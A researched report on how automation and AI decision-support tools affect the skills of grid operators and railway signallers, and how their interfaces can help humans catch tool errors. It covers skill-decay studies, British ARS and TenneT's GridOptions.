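The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about automation and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, and leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and the ability to work out what has gone wrong, both of which depend on regular use. Because the automation handles the ordinary cases, the operator no longer practises on them. Only the cases it cannot handle reach the operator, and these tend to be harder than average. The operator therefore needs more skill than before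 but has had less practice.

A more reliable system may need more spending on training, because operators get fewer chances to practise on the job. Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated system may cope well because they used to run it by hand. Their successors will not have that background, so good results in the first few years after a tool is introduced are weak evidence of how well operators will supervise it later.

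Whether an AI tool is likely to erode grid operators' skill depends on which of their tasks it replaces. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that operators now look for solutions by hand and check them in a simulator, relying heavily on experience. An assistant that recommends solutions to congestion would remove much of that search, while an hourly forecast of battery charge would remove very little. ERCOT's forecasting tools are therefore less of a concern than a tool that proposes switching.

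Bainbridge's argument also applies better to a tool that stops working than to one that is wrong. When an autopilot fails, the pilot has to take over and at least knows there is a problem. An AI tool with the wrong line status does not return control to the operator, so even an operator with the skill to solve the problem has no reason to use that skill.

A grid can become more reliable even as its operators lose skill. Suppose operators without AI face 200 problems a year and mishandle 5 per cent of them, or ten. A tool then takes over 190 and leaves them the ten hardest, of which they mishandle four because they are out of practice. If the tool handles all 190 correctly, the number of mishandled problems falls from ten to four. But if it gets seven wrong without anyone noticing, the total is 11, and the company would have done better without it. Records of how often operators intervene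 would not reveal those seven errors.

### A turbine that operators start once a year

In *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, Andersson (2010) describes how operators in a nuclear control room lose practice. Andersson watched Swedish turbine operators during simulator training and interviewed seven of them about the automatic system that starts and stops the turbine. Operators could let the system run the whole sequence, have it pause after each step, or operate the equipment by hand.

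Most operators preferred the version with pauses. They said the fully automatic sequences were so fast that they could lose track, while the pauses gave them time to check each result and prepare for the next step. But if the automatic system failed, they had to go straight to manual control and search through logic diagrams for the cause, which required some knowledge they had never had to use before.

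They also had few chances to practise. The plant ideally goes through one full shutdown and start-up a year, which takes two shifts, and seven crews share the work. If two crews chosen at random get the practice each year, a crew has a 36 per cent probability of missing it three years in a row (5/7 × 5/7 × 5/7). Simulator training also took place only once a year, with priority given to emergencies.

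One operator accidentally shut the turbine down during a test when he started an automatic sequence without noticing that one of its conditions was not met. Andersson blames this partly on a confusing display and partly on how rarely operators used the system. The operator was out of practice at using the automation, rather than at working without it. Grid operators could have the same trouble with an AI tool that they need only in storms.

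Andersson inferred the loss of skill from operators' lack of practice and from what they said, without testing it. The plant's detailed procedures would also have made up for some of the loss. Grid operators often have less guidance to rely on, since many of their procedures give only general direction.

### Decay, missed experience and retirement

A control room can lose expertise because skilled operators get out of practice, because new operators never acquire the skill, or because people retire and take their knowledge with them. Each problem needs a different remedy. A refresher course may restore a skill that an operator once had, but a newcomer needs initial training. Neither recovers what a retired operator knew, unless a colleague learned it first.

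Operators have worried for decades about losing their skills. A retired supervisor told von Meier that someone who has studied the system all year will probably know how to deal with an emergency, but that with everything automated, "you're standing there with your face hanging down". He had a professional interest in the value of operators and was talking about 1990s automation, but the Nordic operators in Svensson's survey raised much the same concern.

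In *Competence Retention for Non-Routine-Situations in Digital Working Environments*, Conein (2023) looked for skill decay in German chemical and pharmaceutical plants, using 21 interviews and a survey of 50 skilled workers and 160 managers. About half the respondents knew of rare, unplanned problems at their workplace. Roughly two thirds of those said that they or a colleague had at some point not immediately known what to do. When asked why, more than 75 per cent of this group agreed that automation had made some knowledge unnecessary, so people forgot it.

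The 75 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers only a subset of respondents and amounts to a little over 50 of the 210. Rare problems also puzzled people before automation, and the survey has no comparison with less automated plants. Respondents rated reasons that Conein had supplied, and "people forgot because of automation" is easy to agree with. The survey shows that many people in these plants believe they have lost knowledge because of automation, but it can't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

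The interviews are more useful on how workers acquire the skill. One interviewee described walking through a plant as it started up and listening to it "like a concert", in which a wrong note meant a fault. Conein expects the problem to grow because new workers now start in highly automated plants and spend less time with the equipment. In the nuclear plants Andersson studied, by contrast, operators had usually worked for several years as field technicians first. A grid company that recruits operators straight into the control room and gives them an AI assistant on the first day would remove both ways of gaining this experience.

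The loss of practised skill would be hard to see in ordinary performance figures, because new operators with a good tool may handle routine congestion as well as veterans do. The difference would appear only when the tool was wrong, and the veterans might have left by then.

A company that wants to automate may see retirements as an advantage. Von Meier found that quite a few senior people in the industry thought the conflict over automation would end only when a whole generation of operating staff retired. They may have been right, but those retirements would also remove the people who knew about the thin wire.

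### How fast unused skills fade

The best recent figures come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports. It compares people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice.

| What the test measured | Decline per month, in standard deviations | Time until half the gains from training had gone |
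|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | about 6.5 months |
| Accuracy and speed together | 0.06 | about 11 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | about 13 months |

At that rate, a year without practice would lower accuracy by almost one standard deviation. Someone who was average at the end of training would then perform at about the 17th percentile of the newly trained group. Accuracy also fades faster than speed, so an operator who still works quickly may seem more competent than they are.

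These figures cover only skills with a physical component. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the analysis, excludes tests in which people only describe a procedure or recognise the right answer. The figures therefore cover inserting a breathing tube and might cover performing a switching sequence on a console, but they probably do not cover working out why a line reads 180 megawatts.

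An older and much smaller meta-analysis, from 1998, did include mental tasks. It found that skill at mental tasks faded faster than skill at physical ones, and that accuracy faded faster than speed. After more than a year without use, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower. Catching an AI error is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so skill at it probably fades quickly.

If the ability to recognise AI errors did fade like the skills in the 2025 analysis, the effect on a control room would be noticeable but not catastrophic. Suppose training raises an operator's chance of recognising an error, once they check, from 50 to 80 per cent. After six and a half months without practice, half of that gain would be lost, leaving a 65 per cent chance. Using the earlier invented figures for checking and acting in time, the share of errors that operators catch would fall from 36 to 29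 per cent.

Slower diagnosis can also prevent an operator from using the best remedy. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time that an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:30, changing generation takes 15 minutes, and the alarm comes at 14:05. The operator has to decide by 14:15. An operator who diagnoses the problem in six minutes can still change generation, but one who takes 12 must use a faster remedy, which might mean cutting customers off.

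Experienced operators may well do better than these averages. Many of the studies tested people who had only just learned a skill and then did not use it at all. An operator with 15 years of practice has learned the job far more thoroughly and still looks at flows and voltages every day. Tatel also notes that occasional chances to perform a task may affect how quickly skill declines. The averages are probably most relevant to rare tasks, such as restoring the grid after a blackout, and to recently trained operators. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

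### What happened to doctors who used AI

AI may also affect skill in ways other than decay through disuse. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured how well doctors found adenomas without AI, before and after they had begun to use it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marked suspicious areas on the video while the doctor moved the camera.

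The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of examinations they did without AI. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its size is quite uncertain.

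This was an observational study, and something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. It also does not show whether detection would have recovered if the doctors had stopped using AI.

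If AI did cause the fall, ordinary forgetting seems a poor explanation, because the doctors had years of experience and kept doing examinations without AI throughout the three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none. A grid operator could develop the same habit with an alarm assistant. The loss might then appear within months, rather than over the years it takes a workforce to turn over, and might be easier to reverse.

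The comparison with grids is loose. Spotting a growth on a video is mostly perception, and a doctor does it many times a week, whereas an operator who doubts a switching plan has to reason about a network and may see a wrong recommendation only a few times a year. The doctors also had a yes-or-no result for every patient. A grid company could make a similar measurement by testing operators without AI on the same kind of simulated faults before a tool arrives and again six months later, preferably comparing them with operators in a control room that does not yet have the tool.

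### Can AI preserve expertise?

AI could also help record what experts know and teach it to newcomers. Companies have usually tried to do this by interviewing experts, who can't fully explain how they decide. A language model could instead learn from what the experts did.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in maths tutoring. The team gave a language model 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model had to work out the steps behind the experts' replies. For comparison, the team used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with four expert tutors.

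People with no experience of tutoring maths then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The guide based on interviews narrowed the gap to 0.43 points, and the model's guide practically closed it. A guide the model wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the one based on interviews, so the benefit seems to have come from the record of what experts did rather than from the model's general knowledge.

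This is evidence that software can extract some of what experts leave out of their own accounts, though here it extracted mostly kindness. The model's guide made the novices' replies significantly more caring than the interview-based guide did, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. The model's guide included steps for acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement, while the interview-based guide listed encouragement as one of ten options. The novices replied soon after reading the guide, so the experiment does not show whether they learned anything lasting.

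Grid companies have plenty of records to train a model on, including switching logs, measurements and recorded phone calls, but few examples of the events that matter most. The records could include thousands of routine switching operations and perhaps two cases in which an operator distrusted a meter and was right. Logs also record what operators did but often not what they noticed, and they record nothing when an experienced operator looks at a plan and decides to leave the grid alone.

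*Expert Mind* (2026) describes an experimental system for energy companies that tries to capture more of this. It records experts in several media, uses a language model to organise the material, and answers questions about it in conversation. This could help an engineer planning next month's outages who wants to know why nobody trusts a certain breaker. In an emergency, the operator would have to suspect the breaker before asking about it, and knowing to suspect it is a large part of the expert's knowledge. The system would be more useful if it warned operators about the breaker, without being asked, whenever a switching plan involved it.

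Mussi and colleagues go further, proposing assistants that learn from operators while operators learn from them, though they concede that real examples are still limited. An assistant might ask the operator for a solution before revealing its own, which would record how the operator reasoned and preserve some of the practice that Bainbridge worried operators would lose. Asking first would take longer than accepting a recommendation, so a company that bought the tool to save time might be tempted to switch the feature off.

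Companies also have limited time to collect this material. Once operators accept most of a tool's recommendations, the logs mainly record the tool's decisions, and a model trained on them will learn little about human expertise. The most useful records show experienced operators solving problems by themselves, and these are easiest to make before the company introduces the tool.

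## What railway control rooms show

Grid operators are only starting to work with AI, but British railway signallers have worked since about 1989 with software that makes decisions for them. Like grid operators, signallers watch a network on screens, control it remotely and try to stop a local fault from spreading. They keep trains safely apart and decide which goes first when two need the same track.

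The software, called automatic route setting (ARS), follows fixed rules, so it is not AI in the current sense. But unlike the AI tools in grid control rooms, it acts without waiting for approval. Its history shows how experienced people behave after years of working with automation that is usually right but sometimes makes poor decisions.

### How automatic route setting works

The fullest account is *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010), a thesis based on three years inside Network Rail. Network Rail runs Britain's tracks and part-funded the research.

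Sensors on the track show which section each train is in. ARS looks up the train's planned path in the timetable. If no other train needs the same track, ARS requests the next part of the route. If two trains conflict, it chooses which goes first by comparing their delays and other factors, using weightings that programmers chose for that location. It repeats the calculation every ten seconds, so its choice can change before it acts.

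The request then goes to the interlocking, a separate safety system that blocks any route that conflicts with one already set. If the interlocking accepts it, the points (the movable rails at a junction) shift into position and the signal clears. Mechanical interlockings date from the 1800s, and signallers trust the modern versions far more than they trust ARS.

A signaller who disagrees with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has to act before it does. They can set a different route by hand, take one train out of ARS's control, or switch ARS off for part of the area. Most often they place a "reminder" on a signal, which stops ARS from using that signal. Designers meant reminders to protect blocked track, but signallers found them the easiest way to restrain ARS.

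On older control panels, a train stopped at the next red signal unless the signaller set a route for it. With automatic route setting (ARS), the train usually keeps going unless the signaller intervenes. One signaller called this "reverse thinking" and said it required quicker reactions. A grid tool that switched lines by itself would have the same effect, but one that only recommends switching doesn't, because nothing happens unless the operator acts.

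### Mistakes that signallers learn to expect

Balfe interviewed eight signallers and two signalling experts, and analysed recordings of eight earlier interviews. Many of the problems the interviewees described have the same causes as the AI errors discussed earlier.

Wrong input data was a common problem. If a single code is missing from a train's timetable entry, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) does not recognise the train, and the signaller has to route it by hand. In one recording, a signaller found that the timetable sent a train through a section closed for engineering work. ARS also can't detect when a train has broken down. It may give priority to a train that can't move and hold others behind it, without showing the signaller why. This continues until the signaller works out which train is causing the delay and removes it from the system.

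The objective could also be out of date. Programmers wrote ARS before the railway introduced a punctuality measure that penalises trains arriving five minutes late or more, so it took no account of that threshold. Changing the weightings required expensive testing. Signalling centres had a machine for correcting the timetable data, but one interviewee said that using it was "not really anyone's job". A grid company could easily end up with nobody responsible for correcting an AI tool's network model.

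Most of the interviewees liked ARS anyway, because it relieved them of routine work. They coped with its faults by learning where it tended to go wrong and watching those places. One called it "predictably unpredictable". But few could explain how it settled conflicts between trains, and signallers had no standard training in it. The nine-week signalling course didn't cover it, and signallers new to a centre had to learn the workstation with ARS switched off.

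One centre had a simpler version because nobody had paid to program the junctions. It followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts. A signaller there found it very predictable. When it once sent a train in a direction he didn't expect, he first assumed it had made a mistake, then checked the timetable and found that the route had changed. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that simple tools can be easier to check. He knew he could settle the disagreement by looking at the timetable, whereas a signaller who disagrees with a set of weightings has nothing comparable to look up.

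### Six signallers in a simulator

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, compared three ways of working in a training simulator. The participants were six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they used auto-routes, which send every train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. In the third they used ARS. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

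Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9. The simulator scored each run as a whole by comparing the trains' progress with the timetable.

| Way of working | Mean workload before the closure | Mean workload after the closure | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

ARS did well on these measures. Even after the platform closed, signallers using it reported less work than when they ran normal service by hand. Their scores also varied least with ARS. But auto-routes, a much simpler technology, gave most of the benefit. Performance did not differ statistically significantly between auto-routes and ARS, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes.

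Workload rose most sharply with ARS, roughly doubling when the platform closed. Signallers who had been watching suddenly had to block the affected track and route trains around it. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the extra effort went into rebuilding situation awareness. This is plausible, but they did not measure awareness because no validated test for signallers existed.

The researchers did record whether signallers sat up to watch the screens or leaned back, a posture they called passive monitoring. With ARS, passive monitoring averaged about six minutes of each 15-minute period, compared with about 20 seconds when signallers worked by hand. It fell sharply after the closure. The signallers evidently relaxed when they thought they could and became more active when they had to, though posture is a crude guide to attention.

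The experiment resembles an AI error more closely than the nuclear test with the stuck valve does, because ARS had no information about the closed platform and could have kept sending trains there. The signallers managed to restrain it, but a researcher had told them about the closure, so they did not have to notice it themselves. The experiment therefore tested the last of the three steps to catching an error but not the first. It also produced only one performance score per run, so it can't show how well the signallers handled the disruption itself.

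### Does understanding the system help?

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied trust in ARS during real work. They observed 21 experienced signallers at four centres over 24 sessions, recording every five seconds whether each was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something else. Every session ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m., so signallers at the same workstation faced nearly the same trains.

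The signallers divided their time very differently. Individual signallers spent from 1 to 19 per cent of their time intervening and from 16 to 73 per cent monitoring. None left the desk for more than three minutes.

The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. All agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, and most strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. On average, they were neutral about whether they trusted it. The signallers seem to have had a sensible idea of when ARS was reliable, which a single trust score would not have shown.

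Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most at each workstation with those who intervened least. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They rated its feedback and predictability higher and trusted it more overall. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly, although laboratory studies usually find that competence matters most. The signallers may all have already agreed about what ARS did badly.

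The groups were small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers compared the two groups' answers to 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about three comparisons would have been significant by chance. Nine were, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it may well explain some.

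The result is harder to interpret for catching errors because the researchers did not record which interventions were necessary. Someone who understands ARS might avoid pointless interventions, or might leave it alone when they should step in. The signallers who spent the most time on other things were also more likely to trust ARS when they were unsure about one of its decisions, which looks more like a risk than a benefit. The questionnaire relied on signallers' own judgement of how well they understood ARS. A grid company would do better to test understanding by showing operators a situation, asking what the tool will recommend, and comparing their answers with what it does.

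### When the normal protection is missing

Accident reports describe what happens when signallers have to work without their usual equipment, which railways call degraded working. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) examined 39 investigation reports and 298 incident log entries for its *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020).

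Before a near miss at Heaton Norris in 2017, a freight train broke down on a branch line. It was off the main lines but still inside the signalling section, so the signaller could not clear the signals for two waiting passenger trains. Under growing pressure, he gave both drivers permission by phone or radio to pass the red signals. But the points were still set for an earlier train and would take one passenger train across the path of the other. One driver saw how the points were set and stopped. The other noticed too late and crossed at 30 miles an hour, narrowly missing the other passenger train.

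In normal working, the interlocking would not have cleared both signals with the points in that position, but spoken permission bypasses this check. In *Passenger train derailment at Bognor Regis station, West Sussex, 22 October 2020* (2020), RAIB warned signallers that they may not be able to rely on the interlocking in degraded working and should use all available information to check the route themselves.

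A fault can also distract a signaller from equipment that still works. In 2015 a signaller in Lincolnshire was dealing with a failure that affected a level crossing. He arranged for an attendant to lower the barriers there and warned the train driver about it, but forgot to lower the barriers at another crossing that the train would reach first. The train passed over that crossing before the barriers were fully down. A grid operator who is busy doing a failed AI tool's work could similarly overlook an ordinary task.

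Lack of practice made some of these situations harder. The signaller in a 2015 derailment at Knaresborough was a manager filling in, and RAIB found that he had not stayed competent because he rarely worked in signal boxes. In a 2008 accident at East Somerset Junction, signalling equipment failed and the signaller did not move a set of points to the correct position (RAIB, 2009). Investigators recommended more simulator practice for rare situations. More than a decade later, RAIB found that some large centres still used their simulators only for new signallers and those who needed extra help.

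These cases are poor evidence that automation itself erodes skill. Heaton Norris has a lever-operated box, and the man at Knaresborough was out of practice because signalling was not his main job. Investigators also had no comparable group of signallers who had never used ARS. If anything, the incident figures slightly favour automation. Computerised centres, where ARS is most common, had fewer misrouted trains and similar irregularities than expected from their share of all incidents, though RAIB warns that differences between the centres could explain this.

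The investigators found that ARS can leave signallers feeling detached from the work, and that their performance is especially likely to suffer when workload jumps after a quiet spell. The most common factor in the 39 reports was experiential knowledge, RAIB's term for the informal knowledge and strategies of experienced signallers. According to Network Rail research that RAIB cites, only about half of this knowledge comes from official documents. That fits what von Meier found among operators of local power networks.

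### Planning ahead in Sweden

Swedish researchers tried to keep dispatchers involved by changing their job. Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004), in *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, observed that dispatchers had to piece together the traffic situation from many separate systems. According to Balfe's summary, Kauppi's research also found that the automatic functions were too complex to predict and sometimes contradicted the dispatcher's own plan, so dispatchers switched them off during disruption.

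The researchers' answer was a system called STEG, described in *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control* (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, 2010). The dispatcher works on a graph with time along one axis and distance along the other, where each train is a line. The dispatcher changes the plan by dragging the lines, and the system works out how each change affects the other trains. The automation carries out the plan at the planned time.

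Suppose two trains are due to meet on a single track at 14:20. Their lines on the graph cross between two stations, so the dispatcher can see the conflict well in advance. The dispatcher can drag one line so that its train waits four minutes at a passing place, which moves the crossing point there. The dispatcher then sees whether the wait delays a third train and, if it does, can try something else.

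With ARS, the signaller tries to guess what the automation will do and block it if necessary. With STEG, the dispatcher makes the plan and the automation carries it out, so the dispatcher knows what should happen next and gets regular practice at solving problems. But STEG will also carry out a bad plan, so it doesn't protect against the dispatcher's mistakes.

STEG went into live use in April 2008 at the Norrköping control centre, which controls part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden. According to Uppsala University's *STEG*, the developers made changes after a first evaluation in May and ran a second test period that autumn. They used interviews, questionnaires, video recordings, operators' diaries and logs of control tasks, but the university's account does not give the results. The railway kept using the system, and Joborn and Hammarberg report in *STEG+CATO* that it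 also introduced STEG at Boden. This suggests that dispatchers found the system workable, but does not show that they caught more errors or that trains ran more punctually.

Dutch signallers work in a similar way, according to Balfe. During disruption they change the timetable, and the automation then routes trains to match it.

### Testing AI dispatchers

Railways are now developing AI to replan after a disruption, which is the part of the job ARS does worst. The European research project AI4REALNET, whose partners include Swiss Federal Railways and Deutsche Bahn, is working on railway assistants and tools for power grids. Its railway work uses Flatland, a simplified simulator in which algorithms schedule trains on a shared network. An algorithm can do well in such a simulator without a dispatcher seeing its plan, so a good score is no evidence that dispatchers could catch its mistakes.

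British signallers already think ARS works well in normal running, so an AI assistant would be better tested during disruption. Researchers could block a platform without telling the assistant or the dispatcher, leave a clue on another screen, and record how long the dispatcher takes to stop trains heading there. They could repeat this with dispatchers who make a plan before seeing the assistant's and with others who see its plan first.

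### How far the comparison with grids goes

The biggest difference between railways and grids is that a train can usually stop. A signaller who is unsure about a route can hold a train at a red signal and take time to think, though this delays the train. RAIB points out that people who wait too long at some level crossings may decide to cross anyway. A grid operator cannot pause the flow of power in the same way. When a line opens, its power moves to other lines at once, and rejecting a tool's remedy for an overload leaves the overload in place.

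Railways also have stronger protection against errors. ARS can send a train the wrong way or make it late, but in normal working the interlocking stops it from setting conflicting routes. On a grid, protection equipment disconnects a line to save it from damage, which can overload another line. Contingency analysis is a closer equivalent to the interlocking, but it can use the same wrong line status as the AI. A signaller can therefore let ARS run without watching it closely, since a missed error will usually delay trains by a few minutes. Doing the same in a grid control room would be much riskier.

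Signallers also get more chances to learn from ARS's mistakes. When ARS sends the wrong train first, the delay is visible within minutes. In the earlier example of four parallel lines, an operator who follows the AI's bad advice sees no harm unless another line fails. If the chance of that is one in 1,000 each time, the operator could make the same mistake for years without finding out. Grid operators are therefore unlikely to learn an AI tool's weak spots the way signallers learned ARS's, just by using it. Someone would have to check the tool's past recommendations against what was in service at the time and tell the operators the results.

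Other lessons carry over more easily. A tool that reduces work in quiet periods can still leave operators with a sudden jump in work when something fails, so a company that cuts staff because of the quiet periods may have too few people in an emergency. Operators also need a quick way to restrict a tool in one part of the network while it keeps working elsewhere. Some signallers relied on ARS to run the rest of their area while they dealt with a problem. That would be harder on a grid, because switching in one area changes flows in others, and the tool would need to know which lines the operator had put off limits.

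## Interfaces that help operators judge a recommendation

Operators can judge a recommendation only against the information they can see, which depends heavily on the interface. Some designs offer several options, some let the operator question the tool, and others show how sure the AI is or what the equipment is physically doing. The example of the four parallel lines is a useful test of these designs. The AI proposes opening one line while its network model still counts another, which is already out, as in service. The only clue is a meter reading 180 megawatts where the model predicts 135.

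### Several options instead of one

TenneT's GridOptions tool offers operators a range of switching plans within a 24-hour horizon and shows the advantages and drawbacks of each. Operators can then compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where many new solar parks had changed the usual flows. The lines at a substation connect to metal conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler, a switch between two busbars, splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes. A plan, which TenneT calls a strategy, specifies which couplers are open in each hour of the day.

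The software first calculates the flows for every permitted combination of couplers in every hour, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure. To do this quickly, it uses the DC approximation, which ignores voltage and reactive power. It keeps combinations that stay within limits for long stretches and then searches for good sequences of them. Each sequence has a cost, which in simplified form is

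cost = w₁ × line loading + w₂ × switching actions + w₃ × open couplers

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each item counts. The software draws many sets of weights at random and finds the cheapest sequence for each set. Some sets favour low loading, and others favour leaving the switches alone.

This produces far more strategies than anyone could read, so GridOptions uses quality-diversity optimisation, a search for solutions that are both good and different from one another. It groups the strategies by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30 a day. If it chose the 20 with the best scores instead, they could all be small variations on one plan, and the whole list would be useless if that plan depended on a breaker the operator distrusted. TenneT's usual simulator then checks the selected strategies with a full calculation.

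Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one hour of the day.

The operator works down from an overview to individual switches. The dashboard first shows the default strategy, with every coupler closed, and marks the hours when loading would be too high. The operator opens a table to see which lines are overloaded, then adds the alternative strategies. After picking a promising one, the operator checks its line loadings in the same way. A drawing of each substation then shows which switches to open or close.

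In the four-line example, comparing strategies would not expose the error, because they all come from the same network model. But the table of loadings gives the operator a prediction, 135 megawatts, to compare with the meter when the hour arrives. A tool that displayed only the instruction to open a line would not allow this check.

A list of options can also leave out a good one. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, used TenneT's data to find every plan worth considering for one highly congested day. They judged plans by the worst line loading after a failure, the number of open couplers, the number of times the topology changes and the hours it spends away from the default. They discarded a plan if another was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one.

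Choosing freely among 100 topologies every hour would give 100²⁴ possible plans for a day. Treating consecutive hours with the same topology as a single block made a complete search possible. If a plan may change topology at most three times, there are only 2,048 ways to divide the 24 hours into blocks (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771). Once the power flows had been calculated, the search took under three minutes. It found plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search, which improves plans through repeated variation and selection, had missed.

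Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions, so it is unclear whether GridOptions misses such plans too. Their search was complete only for the measures it used, which did not include voltage or stability.

TenneT's first deployment gave operators a fixed shortlist of strategies, which TenneT could revise about once a month, and the software recalculated the effects of those strategies for each new day. A new list every day would have taken too long to calculate, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar strategy before using it. The fixed list gives up some diversity, but it probably makes errors easier to catch, because an operator who has used a strategy many times knows roughly what it should do to the flows.

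### What the GridOptions evaluation tested

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions in the control room with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. The test is unusually relevant because most studies of AI advice use students or online workers. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks and could ask for help, and nobody failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

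| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the developers expected | 100 | 3 |

The trust questionnaire also covered operators' familiarity with AI tools and their general confidence in them, so the score of 69 reflects more than their trust in GridOptions. The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence because they come from only three operators. Viebahn and colleagues chose two for doing very well in the first round, and added a third who had done less well to see whether first-round performance mattered. A workload score of zero in such a short, small test is a poor predictor of workload during a busy shift.

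Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not include a poor suggestion from the AI. Task success therefore measures whether operators could navigate the tool and can't be used to estimate how often they would recognise a wrong strategy.

The perfect match with the expected steps is also ambiguous. The developers had divided the work into 20 steps, from deciding to analyse congestion to viewing the switches. Leaving the tool to check a line's status elsewhere would presumably have lowered an operator's score, even though it might have been the right thing to do. The only departure was that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to use. This saves time, but they could miss a switching step that differed from the one they remembered.

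TenneT could repeat the test with one wrong strategy in the list. Eight operators are too few for a precise estimate, since even if all eight rejected the wrong strategy, the result would be statistically compatible with a true rejection rate as low as about 63 per cent. But if several accepted it, TenneT would know that the interface needed work.

### Working on a plan together

Operators already question their tools by comparing one system with another. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators and talked with four during two half shifts in a TenneT control room. In one incident, a line reached 110 per cent of its limit although the forecast had shown no congestion. When the loading rose to 120 per cent, the senior operator simulated two switching options, but neither relieved the line enough. He then isolated part of the grid, which solved the overload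 but sacrificed N-1 security, and arranged for two producers to change their output.

While waiting for this to take effect, he compared the forecast with live measurements. A plant that had declared an output of zero was generating 70 megawatts. GridOptions uses the same forecasting software, so it would have calculated any strategy based on that forecast as if the plant were off.

This is only one incident, but it is direct evidence that a grid operator can trace a problem to a tool's wrong input. But he found the error after the overload had begun, and he had to search several systems to do so. Koster suggests that software could continuously compare forecasts with measurements and flag the differences. That seems particularly useful because the comparison would happen even when nobody suspected an error.

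Marot and colleagues at RTE proposed a broader redesign called Hypervision in 2020. Operators would use a single interface organised around their tasks instead of supervising everything on dozens of screens, and they could exchange information with the AI.

Koster lists reduced cross-checking between systems as one of Hypervision's benefits. This would save time, but the operator found the 70 megawatts by cross-checking. A single interface would therefore need to show where each number came from and whether two apparently separate numbers had the same source.

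*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a two-way version of GridOptions. The tool currently sends options to the operator, who cannot send back conditions for a new search. In the proposed version, the exchange would depend on the time available and how uncertain the forecast was.

| | Real time | Same day | Day ahead |
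|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Equipment has just failed | Congestion is likely but its extent is uncertain | Forecasts disagree about the congestion |
| What the operator does | Limits the search to one region and less than five minutes | Fixes part of a plan and asks for additions | Chooses two forecasts and asks for plans for each |
| What the AI does | Finds remedies and checks them against a further loss | Searches again within those conditions | Tests the plans for each forecast against the other |
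| Outcome | One plan to carry out now | A set of plans to apply in stages | Plans to keep ready while the forecast develops |

In the same-day case, the operator might notice that most of the good strategies split the same substation. The operator fixes that choice and asks the AI for the best second substation. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes both and asks for a third step to use only if the forecast gets worse. The AI then recalculates the plan as new forecasts arrive and alerts the operator if the plan stops working.

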